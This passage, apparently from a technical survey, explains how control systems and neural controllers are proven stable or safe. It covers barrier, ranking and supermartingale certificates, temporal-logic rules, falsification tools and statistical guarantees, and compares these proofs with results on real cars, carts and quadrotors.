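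A function that is zero on the edge of the forbidden region often fails as a barrier function. The loop x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 5x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ from the discussion of level sets is an example. Its runs start with both variables between −0.05 and 0.05, and the rule is □(|x₁| ≤ 1). The candidate |x₁| − 1 fails because the permitted state (1, 1) moves to (5.5, 0.5). No run from the starting set visits (1, 1), but the condition covers every state where B is at most zero. The function x₁² + 100x₂² − 1 works because x₁² + 100x₂² falls at every step. More generally, if a Lyapunov function V has a proven level set V ≤ c that contains all the starting states and no forbidden ones, then V − c is a barrier function.

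In continuous time, checking the boundary is enough. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, require B to have a negative rate of change wherever B = 0. A frictionless oscillator is a counterexample to their claim that such a function exists for every safe system. Every run of the oscillator is a circle around its rest point, so a run that starts within distance 1 of rest never reaches distance 2. But a run that crosses the boundary inwards must cross it outwards again to complete its circle, so no boundary can have only inward crossings.

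Han and Sanfelice (2020), in *Linear Temporal Logic for Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, handle this case with a weaker condition that also allows B to stay constant near the boundary. They study hybrid systems, whose states change continuously but can also jump. One example is a bouncing ball with height h and speed v, under gravity g. The function B = 2gh + v² − 1 compares its energy with a limit. B is constant in flight, and a bounce never increases the speed, so a ball that starts within the energy limit stays within it forever.

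### Eventually at the goal

To prove ◇(goal), one needs a measure of remaining progress. A ranking function W is never negative and satisfies

W(x⁺) ≤ W(x) − d for every state x outside the goal,

where d is a fixed positive number. W can't fall by d forever without becoming negative, so the run reaches the goal within W(x(0))/d steps. Computer scientists use the same argument to prove that programs stop.

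In the k = 0.7 loop, let the goal be |x| ≤ 0.1 and the starting states |x| ≤ 4. Outside the goal, the ranking function W = |x| falls by at least d = 0.05 per step, which proves that every run reaches the goal within 80 steps. The longest run actually takes 11 steps. The exact number of remaining steps is also a ranking function, with d = 1, but computing it for every state means solving the whole problem.

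To prove that a run eventually reaches its goal, a function that falls along the run must drop by at least a fixed amount at each step. In the loop x⁺ = 0.5x, started at 1, |x| falls at every step, yet the run never reaches the goal x ≤ 0. *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations* (Tan and Platzer, 2020) lists this among the difficulties of proving "eventually" rules in continuous time. Another is that a run may end too early. In one of the paper's examples, a state in the plane spirals outwards so fast that it becomes infinite after about 0.58 time units. The function 1 − t falls at a constant rate and seems to prove that the clock reaches 1, but the run no longer exists by then. Tan and Platzer examined five published arguments for such rules and found errors in many of them. Some of the corrected versions need an extra condition, such as that every solution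 exists for all time.

Han and Sanfelice allow the function to slow down near the goal, within limits. In continuous time, they require V to be zero only in the goal region and to satisfy V̇ ≤ −aVᵇ outside it, with a > 0 and b at least 0 but below 1. If every run lasts long enough, it then reaches the goal by time

V(x(0))^(1−b) / (a(1 − b)).

With b = 0, V falls at a constant rate. In the excluded case b = 1, V may decay only exponentially and never reach zero. For example, a state x that starts at 1 reaches zero in exactly 2 time units if it shrinks at the rate √|x|, but never reaches zero if it shrinks at the rate |x|.

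### Staying near the goal

Proving the rule ◇□(near the goal) requires both functions. The ranking function proves that runs enter a region, and the barrier function proves that they don't leave it afterwards.

The k = 2.3 loop has an unstable equilibrium, but it satisfies ◇□(|x| ≤ 0.5) from every initial state with |x| ≤ 4, meaning that every run eventually enters the goal region |x| ≤ 0.5 and stays there. Outside the goal region, W = |x| falls by at least 0.1 per step, so every run enters within 40 steps. The barrier function |x| − 0.5 shows that it stays there.

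| | Lyapunov function V | Barrier function B | Ranking function W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere | At most zero at the start, positive at forbidden states | Never negative |
| Change in one step | Falls everywhere except at the equilibrium | May rise or fall, but can't become positive | Falls by at least d outside the goal |
| Rule for runs in the proven set | Convergence to the equilibrium | □(safe) | ◇(goal), with a deadline |
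| Implies convergence | Yes | No | Only if the goal is the equilibrium itself |

A single Lyapunov function provides both a barrier function and a ranking function for every tolerance, so a separate pair isn't needed for each one. Suppose the Lyapunov conditions for V are proven on the level set V ≤ c, including its edge, and choose any positive number a below c. Then V − a is a barrier function for runs that have entered the region V ≤ a. On the states where a ≤ V ≤ c, the drop in V has a positive minimum, so V is also a ranking function for reaching that region.

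Edwards and colleagues define another useful combination, "reach-avoid-remain", which in temporal logic is safe U (goal ∧ □ final), where the final region contains the goal. The simpler rule "reach while avoid", safe U goal, is weaker than it may seem, because a run may leave the goal afterwards and enter the forbidden region.

### Rules that need memory

To prove a rule about the order of events, the verifier needs a memory of where the robot has been. A program translates the formula into an automaton, whose memory takes one of finitely many values and changes according to which atomic predicates are true. The verifier then analyzes the pair (x, q), where x is the state of the loop and q is the current memory value.

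For the rule ¬west U east, the memory starts at "waiting". It changes to "done" if the robot reaches the east first or to "failed" if it reaches the west first, and then stays there. The rule holds exactly when the memory reaches "done", so a ranking function on the pair (x, q) is enough. Suppose the clockwise robot starts with x₂ ≥ 1.2 and |x₁| < 1. Its next x₁ is 0.9x₂, which is at least 1.08, so it is in the east after one step. The function that is 1 while the memory is "waiting" and 0 once it is "done" proves the rule. The anticlockwise robot is in the west after one step, so its memory changes to "failed".

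Proving a patrol rule requires a memory that keeps switching forever. In the k = 2.3 loop, every nonzero state with |x| ≤ 0.5 changes sign at each step, so it should satisfy □◇(x > 0) ∧ □◇(x < 0). The memory stores a target sign and switches to the other sign when x has the target sign. Let W be 0 if x has the target sign and 1 otherwise. Whenever W is 1, it falls to 0 in the next step. When W is 0, the memory switches and W may rise again. The memory therefore switches infinitely often, so x takes each sign infinitely often, which proves the rule.

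This pattern covers all of LTL. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, use automata whose acceptance condition, named after Streett, consists of pairs of regions (A, B). For each pair, the run must visit A only finitely often or B infinitely often. The rule ◇□p, for example, has A = "not p" and an empty B. For a loop without randomness, a nonnegative function W proves the condition for one pair if

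W falls by at least d at every state in A but not in B,

W does not rise at any other state outside B,

W may change in any way at states in B.

If the run visits B only finitely often, W never rises after the last visit. Each later visit to A lowers W by at least d, so the run can visit A only finitely often. The drawback is that, in the worst case, the size of the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

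Han and Sanfelice use simpler automata, for formulas that a finite part of a run can satisfy. One of their examples is ◇p₃ ∧ (p₁ U p₂), but the automaton they print checks for p₃ only after p₂. Runs in which p₃ comes first can also satisfy the formula, so the certificate proves a stricter rule than the one stated. For formulas with a single operator, their conditions match the pattern above, with a barrier for □, a finite-time Lyapunov function for ◇ and a combination of the two for U.

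### Random systems

Suppose a loose cable cuts off the motor of the k = 0.7 loop at random in half of all steps. Near zero, each step multiplies the state by either 0.5 or 1.2. The size |x| may rise for several steps, but its expected next value is 0.85|x|. A quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value is called a supermartingale, and it replaces the functions above. The conclusions are then about probability. For example, the state diverges if the motor stays off forever, but this has probability zero.

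A nonnegative supermartingale that starts at V₀ has probability at most V₀/c of ever reaching a level c. From x = 0.1, the state therefore has probability at most 10% of ever reaching size 1. The function |x|³ is also a supermartingale here, and it lowers the bound to 0.1%. The true probability is at least 1 in 8,192, because thirteen failures in a row at the start are enough to bring the state to size 1.

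*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) surveys this work and matches theorems from probability to types of rule. Bounds like V₀/c prove safety, and convergence theorems prove rules with "eventually" or "again and again". *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) gives the first supermartingale certificate for all of LTL, for rules that hold with probability 1. Its algorithm finds the certificate functions and the controller if they exist as polynomials of a chosen form. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extends these certificates to rules that hold with at least a given probability.

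Such a certificate may not exist even if the rule is true. Abate and Ichtchenko give the example of a casino that lends money. A gambler with no debt wins or loses a dollar on a fair coin flip. When the gambler is in debt, the probability of winning drops to (1 − ε)/2. The casino wants to know whether the gambler eventually stays in debt forever, written ◇□(debt).

With ε = 0.1, each fall into debt has an 18% chance of being final. A gambler who recovers will fall into debt again with probability 1, so eventually one fall is final. But the expected time until the next fall is infinite. If there were a function whose expected value dropped by a fixed amount per step, that time would be finite, so no such function exists.

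Abate and Ichtchenko handle cases like this by dividing the rule into two tasks, proving that runs reach certain regions and proving that they stay there. If a rule holds with probability 1 and the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a certificate of this kind always exists. The gambler's wealth in dollars can be numbered this way, but the real-valued state of a physical plant cannot. The division also works for real-valued states, but researchers lack a complete way of proving that runs reach the regions in that case.

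### Learning the certificates

Most of these functions are hard to guess, so researchers train networks to represent them. They use the same cycle of training and counterexamples as for Lyapunov functions and change only the penalty. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate's *Fossil 2.0* (2023) is a tool that does this for seven properties, including safety, region of attraction and reach-avoid-remain. Its first version covered only stability and safety. Fossil 2.0 can train a controller at the same time and uses the solvers Z3, dReal and CVC5 for the proofs.

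The verified controllers have been small. The steering network that Zhao and colleagues proved safe with a barrier had five hidden neurons. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, report that comparable proofs for unlimited time had only covered networks with at most 30 neurons. Network verifiers have since become faster. At VNN-COMP 2026, for example, three tools settled every case of cersyve, the benchmark that requires barrier-like proofs.

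Abate also mentions work by Rickard and colleagues, who drop the solver and use the training samples to bound the probability that the certificate is wrong. This scales better, but it gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

### Proving the control rule first

A barrier function for a trained controller has to account for the plant and the network together. Teuber and colleagues separate the two. Their method has four steps:

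1. Write a rule that says which actions are allowed in each state.
2. Prove in differential dynamic logic, the logic that can state stability exactly, that any controller obeying the rule keeps the plant safe forever. The proof supplies an invariant, a set of states that runs never leave.
3. Derive a formula that compares the current state with the chosen action and is true only if the rule allows that action.
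4. Check that the network's action satisfies the formula in every state of the invariant.

The last step concerns a single pass through the network, so the verifier no longer has to compute how the plant moves. After retraining, an engineer has to repeat only this step.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a toy example of a car that must stay at a position p > 0 and chooses its velocity v at least once every T seconds. Each choice must satisfy p + Tv > 0. If T is 2, a network that computes v = −0.4p passes because p − 0.8p is positive, but one that computes v = −0.6p fails.

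The main example is a car following another on a single lane. The follower can count on only a minimum braking force, while the leader may brake harder. The invariant is that if both cars braked now, they would stop without touching. For example, suppose both drive at 20 m/s, and the follower can brake at 4 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s². The follower needs 50 metres to stop and the leader 25, so if each car is 5 metres long, their positions must be more than 30 metres apart.

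Braking is then always allowed. Keeping the same speed for a reaction time of one second requires 50 metres, and accelerating at 4 m/s² requires 74, because the follower must still be able to stop afterwards. Prebet and colleagues proved in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that this rule prevents collisions forever, for any values of the constants. The main proof ran in about 15 seconds.

Then they checked two trained networks, and both failed. The first had 14,917 regions of states in which it broke the rule, and it crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 simulated runs with a leader that braked hard. The second, a smaller network trained on data with more emergency braking, had no crashes in 1,000 such runs. But the verifier found 11,059 regions with violations, and simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes.

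In 40 of these cases, the car would have crashed even if it had braked, which the proof rules out. The cause was the simulator's coarse time steps, and finer steps removed these crashes. In almost all of the cases, the network's own action still caused a crash.

Teuber and colleagues had more success with networks, each with 270 hidden neurons, that advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. They took the rule from an earlier proof and checked eight cases, one for each previous piece of advice, with the other aircraft in level flight.

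| Network | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | Proved safe | 21 minutes |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | Proved safe | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft, after six other kinds of advice | Unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |
| Car, first network | Unsafe | 3.6 hours |
| Car, second network (32 neurons) | Unsafe | 1.9 hours |

The times for unsafe networks are long because the tool lists every region with a violation. In the aircraft cases, it found the first violation after 2 to 83 minutes. In one case, the network's advice to a climbing pilot is to reverse and descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The two proofs don't extend to climbing or descending aircraft, because a partial search of those conditions found violations for both networks. The proofs also leave out the advice "clear of conflict".

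These proofs cover only safety. A car that stops and never moves again also obeys the rule. Proving that the car arrives somewhere, or that its distance to the leader settles, would also require a ranking or Lyapunov function.

### Dividing the state space into cells

Finite abstraction can prove a temporal formula without a certificate. A program divides the state space into finitely many cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another if some state in the first can move into the second. Every run of the loop therefore follows a path in the resulting graph. A second program, called a model checker, tests whether all paths satisfy the formula. If they do, so do all runs.

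An example is the k = 0.7 loop with positive states, cells of width 0.5 and the rule ◇(x ≤ 0.5). The cell from 2 to 2.5 and the cells between it and the goal have arrows only to lower cells, so every path from the 2 to 2.5 cell reaches the goal within four steps. But the cell from 2.5 to 3 contains states that move to values between 2 and 2.6, so it has an arrow to itself, and the graph contains a path that stays there forever. The model checker can't rule out this path, although no real run follows it.

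Smaller cells remove the false path. In this part of the loop, a cell with upper end b has no arrow to itself if its width is at most 1 − 0.2b. This limit is 0.4 at b = 3, 0.2 at b = 4 and 0.02 at b = 4.9. Near the edge of the region of attraction, runs move so slowly that the cells must be arbitrarily small. When the check succeeds, the length of the longest path from each cell to the goal is a ranking function, so the model checker produces the certificate automatically.

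This method is limited by the number of cells, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 50 cells per variable, a drone's 12 variables require about 2.4 × 10^20 cells. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve. The total must then be multiplied by the number of memory values in the automaton.

Abate notes that algorithms either take a long time to build a small graph or quickly build a very large one, and presents certificates as a way to avoid this tradeoff. But once built, the graph can be used to check any LTL formula, including rules for which nobody has found a certificate. For random systems, the graph's arrows carry probabilities, and tools such as PRISM and Storm can compute the probability that a rule holds. To prove stability, the arrows would need weights like those Prabhakar and García Soto use.

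### What no algorithm can decide

Neither kind of property has a general algorithm once time is unlimited. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues proved this for stability in *The Stability of Saturated Linear Dynamical Systems Is Undecidable* (2001). Their systems have the form

x⁺ = sat(Ax),

where A is a matrix and sat limits each component to values between −1 and 1, as in the small loop. This is a simple recurrent neural network. No algorithm can take any such matrix and always answer correctly whether the origin is globally asymptotically stable. Local asymptotic stability is easy by comparison. Near the origin nothing saturates, so it is enough to check that all eigenvalues of A have absolute value below 1.

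Unlimited-time reachability was already known to be undecidable for networks of this type. In the 1990s, Siegelmann and Sontag showed that these networks can simulate any computer program, so deciding whether a network ever reaches a given region would require deciding whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in general. The problem is undecidable even for a single starting state. If the network reaches the region, simulating it with exact arithmetic will eventually show this, but no algorithm can confirm every case in which it never does.

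This undecidability also means that, for any form of certificate a program can check, some safe networks have no certificate. Otherwise, one could decide whether a network is safe by simulating it while trying every possible certificate in turn. If the network were unsafe, the simulation would eventually reach a violation, and if it were safe, the search would eventually find a certificate. The result of Abate and Ichtchenko doesn't contradict this, because it guarantees that a function exists, not that anyone can write it down or check it.

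Once someone has proved a control rule and supplied its invariant, an algorithm can always determine whether a given ReLU network obeys the rule, provided the formulas are polynomial. According to Teuber and colleagues, their method's worst-case running time is exponential in the number of neurons and doubly exponential in the number of inputs. Finding the rule and the invariant is the undecidable part of the problem, and people did that work in the aircraft and car studies.

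## From the model to the real system

The proofs so far concern equations, which a real machine follows only approximately. To find out what the machine does, engineers have to run it and study the recordings, which are always finite in length.

### What a recording can settle

A single run that reaches 3.1 refutes the rule "always stay below 3", but no finite recording can confirm or refute convergence, which is a liveness property. If the state has fallen to 0.01 when the recording stops, it may keep halving, or it may climb back to 0.1 and oscillate there forever. If it has grown to 50, it could still return to zero.

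Trusted equations rule out some of these continuations. If the k = 0.7 loop describes the machine exactly, one recorded state of 6 proves that the run diverges, and a state of 0.5 proves that it converges. Testers who don't trust the equations usually replace convergence with a timed rule such as

□_[100,200](|x| ≤ 0.1).

A 200-step recording always shows whether a run satisfies this rule, but an unstable system can pass and a stable one can fail. With k = 2.21, each step near zero multiplies the state by −1.01, so the equilibrium is unstable. A run from 0.01 still satisfies the rule, because it doesn't exceed 0.1 until step 232. With k = 0.21, the factor is 0.99 and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, but a run from 1 violates the rule because it takes 230 steps to come within 0.1. A tester can tighten the tolerance or lengthen the window, but the test will never cover smaller oscillations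 or later failures.

### Searching for a violation

Falsification, the search for a run that breaks a rule, usually relies on the robustness degree ρ. A program chooses a starting state and an input signal u, simulates the run, computes ρ, and uses it to choose the next attempt. The search tries to solve

minimise ρ(φ, run from x(0) with input u) over all permitted x(0) and u,

and it stops as soon as ρ is negative, since that run is a counterexample.

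*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each input has seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, so ρ is about 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, which breaks the rule, with ρ at about −0.2. A pass-or-fail check would rate the first input the same as leaving the car parked, because both stay within the limit.

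Many falsifiers use simulated annealing. They change the current input slightly at random and keep the change if ρ falls. If ρ rises by Δ, they keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T shrinks during the search. A change that raises ρ by 0.2 has a 14% chance of being kept when T = 0.1 and a 2% chance when T = 0.05. Keeping some of these changes early on helps the search leave a region that contains no violation but where every small change raises ρ.

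Searching for safety violations by simulation is slower with neural controllers because each simulation evaluates the network many times. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents Synthify, a tool that replaces the network with a proxy to speed up the search. The proxy is a short program made of one or a few linear controllers that imitate the network. If an input breaks the rule with the proxy but not with the real network, Synthify uses that input to improve the proxy. When a specification combines several rules, Synthify tries to break one at a time, so that the search doesn't keep breaking the easiest one.

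Shi and colleagues tested eight systems whose controllers had 440 to 1,200 neurons. They ran 50 searches on each and repeated the experiment ten times. Synthify found a violation in every search, while the established tool PSY-TaLiRo found one in 54.5% of searches on average. Where both tools found violations, Synthify took 2.6 seconds for each and PSY-TaLiRo took 33.2. Shi and colleagues left out seven other systems that had shown no violations in an earlier study, so the 100% success rate doesn't mean that learned controllers always fail.

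On three of the systems, including one that keeps eight cars at safe distances, PSY-TaLiRo found no violations in 500 searches, although violations existed. An engineer who relied on that tool alone might have concluded that these controllers were safe.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues let a language model choose the inputs. The language model receives the rule, the names of the inputs and outputs, the latest results, and the moment in each run that determined ρ. The method ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 competition rules, and for six rules the first simulation broke the rule in every run. Four of the 21 rules concern neural controllers, and its results on those were much more mixed. The table compares the method with random inputs and with FReaK, which learns a linear model of the system and uses reachable sets to choose promising runs. The FReaK figures come from the falsification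 competition that Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*.

| Rule | FReaK | Language model | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controller, rule NN | 10 of 10 runs, 2.0 simulations | 1 of 10, 97 simulations | 10 of 10, 38.6 simulations |
| Neural controller, rule NNβ | 10 of 10, 30.9 | None | None |
| Neural controller, rule NNx | 10 of 10, 192.3 | 10 of 10, 1.0 | None |
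| Steam condenser with a recurrent network | 10 of 10, 45.1 | None | None |

The simulation counts are averages over successful runs. To save money, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues allowed the language model only 100 simulations per run, compared with 1,500 for the other tools. They also used gpt-5-mini, a small model well behind the current ones, so the table probably understates what the method can do now. Even so, random inputs beat the method on the first rule, needing fewer than 100 simulations on average.

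Proof methods can narrow the search for violations. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) computes bounds on ρ for groups of runs, discards the groups that provably satisfy the rule, and searches only the rest. This cut the time to find violations by up to 98% for a water tank and a car engine. The controllers were ordinary programs, and a neural network modeled the plant. The method assumes a known limit on the difference between that network and the real plant.

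### Guarantees from random samples

The inputs in such a search do not represent any particular population, so a search that finds no failures gives no estimate of how likely failures are. Random sampling gives such an estimate, most simply by counting failures, as in the earlier example of 1,000 runs. A sample of 459 runs without a failure is enough to show with 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs fail, because 0.99^459 is just under 0.01.

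*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) uses a guarantee of this form with the same two percentages. A run counts as a failure if it breaks a safety limit or its total score falls below a stated bound, so one certificate covers safety and performance up to a fixed time.

Conformal prediction gives a bound on the robustness degree itself. Suppose a program watches the start of a run and predicts the rest, and ρ̂ is the robustness degree of the predicted run. For each of n recorded calibration runs, one computes how much the prediction overstated the truth:

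Rᵢ = ρ̂ᵢ − ρᵢ.

Let C be the m-th smallest of these numbers, where m is (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. Then a new run satisfies

Prob( ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The proof assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that all orders of the n + 1 runs are equally likely. The new run's R is then equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 values, so it is at most C with probability at least m/(n + 1). With 99 calibration runs and δ = 5%, C is the 95th smallest value. If C is 0.3 and the predicted robustness is 0.5, the true value is at least 0.2 with 95% probability. Since m can't exceed n, the method needs at least 19 runs for δ = 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

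This probability is an average over calibration sets and new runs, so the 95% guarantee can hold even if 2% of the starting states always lead to a violation. The guarantee is of no use for a run that starts in one of those states.

The exchangeability assumption often fails in practice, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*. Calibration runs from a simulator, for example, are not exchangeable with runs of the real machine. If no event's probability differs by more than 10 percentage points between the two settings, a 95% guarantee drops to 85%. Wang and colleagues learn STL rules from data and use a small set of runs from the real setting to reweight the calibration runs.

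*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to assume a limit on how much the distributions differ and widen the bounds to match. If the worst robustness within those bounds is negative, a safety override takes control. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) tests such a bound with 2,000 calibration runs from one distribution and 100 test runs from a shifted one, and repeats the experiment 50 times. Both methods require an estimate of how much the real machine differs from the simulator.

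For stability, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, sample states instead of runs. They want to certify a level set V ≤ c as part of the region of attraction, and they assume that someone has already proved a smaller level set V ≤ c₀. It remains to show that the rate of change V̇ is negative everywhere between the two. Their method estimates the largest value of V̇ there:

1. Start many searches at random points between the two level sets. Each moves towards larger values of V̇, with some random noise.
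2. Divide the final values into blocks and keep only the largest from each block.
3. Fit a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. The upper end estimates the largest possible V̇.
4. Refit the distribution to resampled data to get an upper confidence bound U. Accept the level set if U is negative and the fit passes a statistical test.

The guarantee is that V falls everywhere in the ring, at a confidence level such as 99%. It also assumes that the largest V̇ occurs at one or a few isolated points, and that the searches have run long enough for their random positions to follow a known stationary distribution. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that finite searches can't generally confirm the second assumption, so they call the certificate conditional. They don't say how many samples would be enough.

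On a standard oscillator with two state variables, SCORE certified 83% of the true region, while sum-of-squares programming, an exact method, certified 95% using the same V. With its own simpler V, SCORE certified 37%. SCORE also ran on a system with 500 state variables, whereas the exact method could handle only 20 within the ten-minute limit.

That larger test is weaker evidence than it looks. The system is linear, so ordinary matrix calculations can settle its stability without sampling. The fitted upper end is also very sensitive to ξ in high dimensions. It equals μ − σ/ξ, where μ and σ are the fitted location and scale. For a rounded peak in N dimensions, the theory gives ξ = −2/N, so the end lies one σ above μ with two variables and 250σ above it with 500. With 500 variables, changing ξ from −0.004 to −0.005 moves the end by 50σ.

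| | Counting failures | Conformal prediction | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | At most a fraction ε of runs fail | The next run's robustness exceeds a bound | V falls between two level sets |
| Samples | 459 without failure, for 1% at 99% confidence | At least 99 for a 99% guarantee | No stated minimum |
| Main assumption | Runs come from the stated distribution | New run exchangeable with the old ones | Searches have reached their stationary distribution |
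| Can it use recordings alone? | Yes | Yes | No, it needs the equations |

The last row matters most for a real machine. The first two methods can use recordings of the machine itself, but SCORE's 99% covers only uncertainty about the model's equations, not any error in them.

### What happened on real machines

An early test of a formal proof on hardware used a one-tenth-scale racing car. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer it through a hallway with right-angled turns. The car drove at up to about 2.4 metres per second, and the network received only LiDAR readings, the distances measured by laser beams in different directions. The rule required the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide.

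The verifier, Verisig, proved this for seven of twelve networks that used 21 beams. It ran out of time or crashed on the other five, so their safety remains unresolved. A full scan of 1,081 beams was far too large for it to handle. Each network then drove the real car ten times in a hallway of the same dimensions, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then with the hallway unchanged. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is a weaker requirement than the one in the proof.

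| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Six trained with the method TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Six trained with the method DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

Of the networks with a proof, one was safe in none of its ten runs in the unchanged hallway, and another was safe in only two of ten. The cause was the sensor model. When a beam reflects off a shiny surface, the sensor reports no obstacle in that direction, so the wall appears to have a gap. *Case Study* reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five beams near the turn. A later paper on the same car, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), treats these readings as adversarial noise.

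Ivanov and colleagues conclude that proofs correlate strongly with safe driving when the surfaces are covered. Their counts don't support this, because networks without a proof did equally well under that condition. In the unchanged hallway, the training method predicted success far better than the verdict did. The difficulty of the proof was also somewhat informative. Verisig had to divide the starting strip into pieces of 0.2 centimetres for the two proved networks that crashed most, compared with 0.5 for the five others, a sign that small changes in input strongly affected those two networks.

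Two studies from 2026 compare controllers on a cart that balances a pole and on a small quadrotor. Curcio and colleagues started with a linear controller and a Lyapunov function that proves asymptotic stability for a linear model of the plant. They then trained neural controllers in simulation and enlarged the region of starting states step by step, testing each enlargement with random runs. The final region was 6 times as large as the proved region for the cart and 224 times for the quadrotor.

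On the real cart, runs lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. From 0.2 metres off centre, the linear controller had a recorded settling time of 1,000 steps, so it settled at the end or not at all. The neural controller trained with sensor and motor noise settled in 72 steps, and the one trained without noise needed 699. On the real quadrotor, the linear controller failed with a strong fan blowing, while both neural controllers finished the course. Curcio and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between the linear model and the real quadrotor.

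The controllers didn't always rank in the same order. With the fan on and the cart starting 0.28 metres off centre, the linear controller settled in 118 steps, while the neural controller trained without noise took all 1,000.

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) tested much smaller networks, with two layers of 2 to 32 neurons each. Some controlled the machine directly, and others added a correction to the proved linear controller. In simulation, the combined controllers passed the statistical check at every network size, while the smallest direct controllers for the quadrotor failed it. The combined controllers also flew better in the manufacturer's detailed simulator.

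On the real quadrotor, the result reversed. The direct controller completed the course, but the combined one crashed at both 50 and 100 updates per second. On the cart, the combined controller oscillated slightly at 50 updates per second and swung continuously at 100. Cao and colleagues explain that the linear part depends on an approximate model and performs badly when the plant differs from that model. Both studies come from largely the same group and cover two machines with few runs each, so they show that such reversals happen but not how often.

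Mismatches can also arise before anyone builds hardware. Prebet and colleagues warn that a difference between the proof and the simulator, like the one in their car-following study, can make a trained controller behave unsafely.

### Do stability margins survive modelling error better?

Some engineers expect a stability proof to remain valid despite modelling error more often than a proof of a logical rule, because feedback corrects errors at every step, whereas a small change can push a run across a rule's sharp boundary. In the k = 0.7 loop, a run from 4 comes within 0.1 of zero at step 11, so it just meets an 11-step deadline. If the real plant multiplies its state by 1.21 instead of 1.2, an error of less than 1%, the run takes 12 steps and misses the deadline. It still converges, as it would for any factor below 1.25. Near zero, the equilibrium stays asymptotically stable up to a factor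 of 1.7.

A temporal logic rule can also survive a model error that destroys stability. Suppose the model of a plant has a factor of 1.35 and the controller uses k = 2.3, which the earlier example showed to be asymptotically stable. If the real factor is 1.25, each step near zero multiplies the state by −1.05 and stability is lost. The rule □(|x| ≤ 0.5) still holds if the state starts in that range, as it does for every plant factor from 1.15 to 3.

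Delay is a more serious problem for the claim, because a loop can tolerate large errors in strength and very little lag. With k = 1.2 and the original plant factor of 1.2, the model predicts that any state within 0.83 of zero reaches zero in one step. The controller could respond 83% more strongly before the equilibrium became unstable. Now suppose that measurements reach the controller one step late:

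x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 1.2x(t−1).

Small errors then oscillate and grow by about 10% per step. A run that starts at 0.5, with an initial reading of zero, swings between about −1.2 and 1.2 once the motor saturates. Calculating the phase margin would have revealed this weakness, but only to someone who knew the delay.

Such delays occur in practice. *NeoRacer* (2026), which presents a one-twelfth-scale racing car, lists irregular timing among the reasons learned controllers perform worse on hardware, along with motor limits, sensor noise and model errors. Programs that share a computer compete for its memory, which can delay the controller. The network's own computation can add very little delay. On a microcontroller, the networks that Cao and colleagues tested took at most 0.26 milliseconds per update, and this time varied by less than 25 nanoseconds.

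A logical rule also has a margin, called its robustness degree. If the predicates measure distance and the real run stays within e of the model's run at every step, a robustness degree above e for the model's run ensures that the real run satisfies the rule.

In the delayed-loop example, the model's run is 0.5, 0, 0 and so on, which satisfies □(|x| ≤ 2) with a robustness degree of 1.5. The delayed run stays within about 1.2 of the model's run, so it still satisfies the rule even though stability is lost. The 11-step deadline has a robustness degree of only 0.01 on the model, so a small error could cause the system to miss it.

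Neither margin helps if the error is far larger than the designer expected. For example, when the racing car's LiDAR misses a nearby wall, it reports the maximum distance of 5 metres. The hardware results don't favour stability proofs either, since the controllers built on a linear controller with proven stability did worse. But those proofs used a cruder model than the one used to train the neural controllers, so the comparison reflects the difference in models as much as the difference in properties.

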